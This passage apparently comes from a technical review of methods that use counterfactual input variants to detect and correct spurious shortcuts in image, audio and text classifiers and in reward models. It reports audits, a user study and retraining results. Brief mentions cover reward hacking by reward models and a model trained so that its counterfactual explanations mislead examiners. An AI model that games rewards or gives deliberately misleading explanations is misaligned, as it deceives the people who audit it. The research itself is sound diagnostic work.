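| Bird | Wind | Yes | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | No | Nothing related to clocks |

So the method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, only vaguely. Wind tends to last throughout a recording and has no distinctive moment to pick out, much as blur has no distinctive place in a photo. One of the six audio models identified the wind, but the method discarded its answer because three models had to agree. That rule is meant to remove cases where a single model reports a sound that isn't in the recording.

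Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their score counts only whether the expected concept appears and doesn't penalize extra ones. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also listed a beep and an explosion. They trace the beep to music that the method had cut off abruptly, and the explosion to a burst of clapping that was mistaken for one. Someone who didn't know which shortcut to expect would have to investigate both.

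When nobody has tampered with a model, there is no complete list of its faults to compare against. Bender and colleagues, for example, found the rail-track shortcut using a published dictionary of 6,144 edit directions. Browsing the dictionary the usual way, by looking at the images that activate each direction most strongly, led to "trains", which doesn't distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. When they instead ranked the directions by how many verified flips each produced, rail tracks and graffiti came near the top. Graffiti was the only spurious feature that earlier researchers had reported for freight cars, so the ranking recovered the known feature and found a new one, but nobody can say how many others it missed.

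None of the models in these tests was designed to deceive an examiner, but *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer can train a model so that its counterfactual explanations mislead.

### What people notice in variants

A variant that changes the right feature still fails if the viewer overlooks the change. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Two4Two, a program that generates pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, made of eight blocks. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. The program can change leg position, colour, block shape, posture and background separately.

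The researchers made the legs ambiguous in some pictures and let colour predict the animal in those pictures, so colour was useful to a classifier. They also correlated block shape with the animal, but only in pictures where the legs already identified the animal. Background and posture were unrelated to the animal.

The researchers changed one attribute at a time to find out what the trained classifier used. Changing leg position flipped 41.7% of answers, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Bending the animal's body, which should not matter, flipped 3.6%, nearly as many as block shape. The direction of the changes distinguished the two, as changes in block shape explained 31% of the variation in how the score moved, while bending explained none.

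The study compared three kinds of explanation. In one group, each participant saw rows of variants in which an animal gradually changed from one class to the other. The classifier was an invertible network, which can run backwards and turn its internal features into a picture. If φ(x) stands for the features of a picture x, and w for the weights of the final layer, each variant is

x′ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αw),

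where a larger α produces a larger change in the score. The variants therefore came from the classifier itself rather than a separate generator, but making them required full access to it.

Another group saw 50 ordinary pictures sorted into five columns by the classifier's score, an arrangement that anyone with query access could produce. The remaining group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network, with the relevant parts of pictures highlighted. Participants then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

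All participants had degrees, watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. The researchers kept 192 of the 240 people who completed the study, removing those whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier | Variants | Sorted pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
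| Leg position | Yes | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Overall, people did not do significantly better with variants than with sorted pictures (p = 0.441). Variants helped them recognise the colour bias, the kind of feature an examiner would most want to find, but also made them more likely to wrongly suspect the background. Both differences were significant (p = 0.033), although the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

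Participants made mistakes about the background because the variants also changed it slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.440 for the animal's colour and 0.045 for the background. Of the participants who explained their answers, 29 saw no change in the background and correctly called it irrelevant. Another 21 saw the change, and 12 of them took it as evidence that the background mattered.

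With sorted pictures, only 59.2% of people found the colour bias in this study, and 49% did in a preliminary one. In an earlier trial, *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) showed 30 people 150 sorted pictures from a slightly different set, and 43% noticed that colour mattered. Some participants in the later study reasoned that colour could not be relevant because both animals appeared in blue. Most people who expected such a strict rule failed to find the bias, whichever explanation they saw. A spurious feature that only makes one class more likely has exceptions, so people who look for a perfect pattern tend to dismiss it.

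The task was also easier than a real audit, because the questions named all five attributes, so participants had to consider block shape even if they would never have thought of it themselves. The study therefore shows how well people judge listed features, and finding an unlisted one is probably harder. Changes can also be less clear in photos. Bender and colleagues note that methods that produce one variant per photo often make a change too faint to see or alter several properties together.

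*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a user study, tested visualisations from six explanation tools on biased models, including models that assess loan applicants. It reports that the better people understood a visualisation, the less they trusted the biased model. This suggests that a confusing explanation can leave people more confident in a faulty model than a clear one would, though the study didn't use edited images.

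*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gave 41 people realistic credit applications over two days to learn which suggested changes they preferred. Such preferences matter to applicants but are a poor guide to finding spurious features. Applicants can't change their race, so a search limited to changes they could make would never test race, even if the model relied on it.

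## Does retraining on altered inputs remove the reliance?

If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, retraining it on data in which snow no longer predicts the animal should improve its accuracy most on wolves on grass and dogs on snow, where the background suggests the wrong animal. Accuracy on wolves on snow should not improve and may fall slightly, because the shortcut was helping there. If the classifier never used the snow, there are no such errors to correct. Retraining therefore also tests the diagnosis, although it produces a new model instead of examining the original.

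To look for this pattern, researchers divide the test data into groups, one for each combination of label and feature. Average group accuracy weights every group equally, regardless of size. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, usually one where relying on the feature leads to the wrong label.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

The 2023 study of ovarian follicles introduced a way to retrain on variants, called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). The biased classifier is the student, and a teacher who knows the task corrects it:

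1. For each training image, search for variants that flip the student's answer.
2. Show them to the teacher, who decides whether the correct label has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the variant to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the student on the enlarged dataset.
5. Make new variants from validation images and measure the share of flips that the teacher accepts. This share is the feedback accuracy. Repeat the procedure if it is still low.

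In the wolf example, the altered photo of a wolf on grass is added to the training data with the label "wolf". The original collection lacked photos of this kind. Nobody has to know in advance that snow is the problem, or record which photos contain it. Delzer and Bender discard the flips that the teacher accepts, because these mostly resemble images that are already common, but Hackstein and Bender keep them.

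Most experiments replace the human teacher with a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) compares several teachers on Square, the synthetic images in which background brightness is the spurious feature. The classifier improved when the teacher was a human, a network or a program that checked where the image had changed. A teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

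Random labels do harm, so that control doesn't show what effect extra images alone would have. A better control is ordinary augmentation with the same diffusion model, which raised average group accuracy on Square from 51.1% to 54.9%, compared with 94.5% for CFKD.

### Comparison with methods that need group labels

Two widely used alternatives, Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, require someone to label the groups first. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average loss of ordinary training with the loss of the worst group:

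minimise max_g R_g(f),

where R_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, it trains on all groups and gives more weight to those with high losses. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's final layer, on a set with equal numbers from every group. It assumes that the network has already learned the valid feature and merely gives the spurious one too much weight.

Delzer and Bender tested these methods on five image collections, four of which they sampled in two versions. Each sample had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 98% of images, which left eight training and two validation images in each of the two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, the feature was uninformative within one class, so there was only one minority group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. DFR and Group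 DRO were given correct group labels.

| Dataset | Before | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Square, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 78.0 |
| Smiling with copyright tag, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Smiling with copyright tag, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 84.4 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
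| Tumour tissue, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Tumour tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Its mean over all nine was 84.1%, compared with 71.3% for Group DRO, 68.8% for DFR and 64.7% before retraining. RR-ClArC, which penalises a network for responding to the direction that represents the spurious feature, came second with a mean of 78.9%.

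The gains on symmetric Square follow the pattern the diagnosis predicts. The original classifier was almost perfect on the two large groups and almost always wrong on the two small ones, so nearly all the improvement came from images with misleading backgrounds.

On asymmetric tumour tissue, CFKD left average performance unchanged and lowered performance on the worst group. Delzer and Bender inspected the variants but couldn't find the cause, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge edited tissue.

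The comparison favours CFKD in some ways. Bender helped devise CFKD, and the CFKD and Group DRO figures match those in the 2025 paper wherever the datasets overlap, so this is not an independent replication. CFKD's teacher had also learned from balanced data, although the other methods had perfect group labels.

DFR was at a disadvantage because it reused 32 training images in most cases, whereas its designers recommend fresh data for the final layer. The classifier had usually memorised those images already, so there were no errors left to correct and the layer hardly changed. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the classifier initially got 81.6% of them right, DFR came second on average group accuracy and first on worst-group accuracy.

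### Why two validation images are too few

Researchers usually choose a method's settings by validation accuracy, but a group of two images can score only 0%, 50% or 100%. Misclassifying one of those images lowers the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

If a poor setting produces a classifier that gets 40% of minority images right, that classifier has about a 2.6% chance (0.4⁴) of getting all four minority validation images right. If someone tries 100 such settings and the classifiers' errors are independent, there is a better than 90% chance that at least one will get all four right and look like a success.

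Delzer and Bender's results show signs of this. On the symmetric smiling data, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automated tool. Only 20% of the images the tool assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there, so better labels are unlikely to explain the higher score. Another method, P-ClArC, removes the spurious direction at one layer of the network. On the asymmetric blond-hair data, the first layer did best in validation, but the sixth did best in the test.

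CFKD depends less on those few images because it selects a model by feedback accuracy. With four variants for each of 200 validation images, the teacher can give up to 800 verdicts. The quality of the teacher and the variants still limits how good the selection can be.

### Retraining the text classifiers

Ravuru and Srivastava also retrained BERT and RoBERTa, but on original training texts rather than the ones UNMASK had edited. They used the code for each confirmed pattern to group the original texts by label and by whether the pattern was present, then drew equal numbers from each group. They used the edited texts to measure reliance after retraining.

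For the models trained on MNLI, the most relevant test is HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words. The hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of them, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment gets about half right. BERT's score rose 12.58 points, from 52.4% to 65.0%, with the most successful of several retraining methods. That method trains a small model whose only input is which patterns are present, and gives the main model less credit for answers the small one already predicts. It also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. RoBERTa, which started at 74.5%, gained 4.1 points.

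BERT's gain came from the pairs where words shared by the premise and hypothesis point to the wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5% when the hypothesis rearranged words from the premise, though this varied widely between training runs. It rose from 1.4% to 19.3% when the hypothesis copied an unbroken stretch of the premise. Judging from the overall scores, accuracy fell from about 99% to 94% on the other half of the pairs, where shared words point to the right answer. A small loss there is expected if the diagnosis is right, but much of the reliance remained, since 19.3% is still far below chance.

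The edited pairs confirm this. After BERT was retrained with three versions of DFR, removing the patterns shifted its probabilities about 60% less than before. But relying less on the patterns didn't necessarily make BERT better at judging the sentences. The version of DFR that retrained only the final layer reduced the shift by 62%, yet worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by label and negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%.

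On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the same simple method worked best. Each group pairs one of the two labels with one of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 58.97% to 71.84%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

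The film reviews served as a negative control. UNMASK had found no reliance on words such as "terrible" and "superb", and retraining on groups defined by such words changed BERT's accuracy only from 92.07% to 91.85%. This result is consistent with the diagnosis but supports it only weakly, because it comes from one training run and a gain confined to the few reviews where such a word is misleading would barely change overall accuracy.

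### Reward models that see the feature lose

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, so the equivalent correction is to add training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, the average gap between how often their models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and the models kept their performance on RewardBench, a general test. Disagreement between the models and people on individual pairs (miscalibration) fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

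Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 34% of pairs, and retraining brings a reward model to the same rate. If the model's choices are unrelated to theirs, the two will still disagree on 45% of pairs (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). Retraining can correct how often a model favours length without teaching it when extra length is useful. A rule that always ranks the version with the feature lower would also be wrong for structure, since people usually preferred the structured answers.

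He and colleagues start from real human preferences. They leave the preferred answer unchanged and insert a suspected feature, such as more polished language, into the rejected one. After checking that the preferred answer is still better, they retrain the reward model to minimise

−log σ(R(preferred) − R(edited rejected)),

where R is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the polished answer scores higher, the loss is large, and training pushes its score down relative to the other. He and colleagues report less reward hacking on benchmarks built to detect it, with general ability largely preserved.

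In this design, only the losing answers have been rewritten, so a reward model could lower its loss by penalising traces of rewriting instead of the inserted feature. CFKD is less prone to this problem when its false flips run in both directions, because generated images then appear under both labels.

### When the edits cover too little

Training on edited data doesn't always help. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) found that it can fail when the edits cover too few features. If every edit to a film review changes an adjective, a model can learn to rely on adjectives and neglect other valid evidence that was left unedited. The edits can also strengthen spurious correlations already in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this work as a reason not to train on their edited texts, so UNMASK's gains come from rebalancing and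 don't show that this problem is solved.

In more recent image experiments, the effect of retraining also depended on what the variants changed. Bender and colleagues replaced only the method CFKD uses to make the variants. The table gives average group accuracy in percent.

| Source of the variants | Square | Smiling with copyright tag | Tumour tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 51.1 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
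| ACE | 51.1 | 79.4 | 55.3 |
| DiME | 51.1 | 62.1 | 48.4 |
| FastDiME | 88.1 | 60.6 | 50.8 |
| Smooth counterfactual explorer | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

ACE matched the explorer on the small copyright tag but achieved nothing on Square, where the misleading feature fills the background. Bender and colleagues explain that some methods favour features that occupy few pixels. The group's later runs gave DiME much better results on Square, so the exact ranking is uncertain. A failed retraining doesn't refute a diagnosis, because the variants may not have changed the feature. The Square classifier, for example, certainly relied on the background.

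### Why an improvement leaves the diagnosis open

Retraining with an incomplete or mistaken list of features can also raise worst-group accuracy. For comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava defined groups in CivilComments by the ten single words most strongly associated with a label. All ten were insults, and none named any of the eight identities. Retraining with DFR on these groups still raised mean worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 64.8%, although results varied considerably between runs. With another retraining method, the insults gave 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for UNMASK's features. Someone who saw only the improvement could have concluded that insults were the only problem.

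CFKD improved classifiers even when Bender and colleagues had planted no correlation. They infer that the teacher also corrected reliance on other, unknown features. Hackstein and Bender found a similar improvement on tumour tissue after removing the differences between hospitals. With 100 tumour images and ten times as many healthy ones, CFKD raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed tumours and false alarms, from 87.8% to 92.0%.

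They suggest that a small class makes chance correlations likely. An irrelevant yes-or-no feature takes the same value in all n images of a class with probability 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 16 for five images. For 100 images the probability is negligible, so perfect coincidences can't explain this gain. Weaker correlations might explain it, but so might the 1,000 extra images, whose labels came from a teacher trained on better data.

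Worst-group accuracy can't show whether a retrained classifier still relies on spurious features, because it covers only the groups someone has defined. Suppose the wolves in the training photos have both snow and tracking collars, and the added variants replace the snow but keep the collars. Snow no longer predicts the label but the collar still does, so the retrained classifier may rely on the collar more than before. Accuracy for wolves on grass would still rise, as long as the test wolves also wore collars.

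Searching for new input variants with the retrained model is a more direct check. In examples from Bender and colleagues, the variants changed the copyright tag or the size of the follicle before retraining, and the smile or the inner cells afterward. Such examples can show that the model now uses the valid feature, but they can't rule out that it still uses others.

Delzer and Bender found unplanned features in their own data. In one tumour-tissue sample, a black bar covered part of some images, all of which showed healthy tissue. In the blond-hair data, faces often grouped by background colour when the researchers were trying to sort them by sex. Nobody had labelled either feature, so the researchers could not measure whether the retrained classifiers relied on it.
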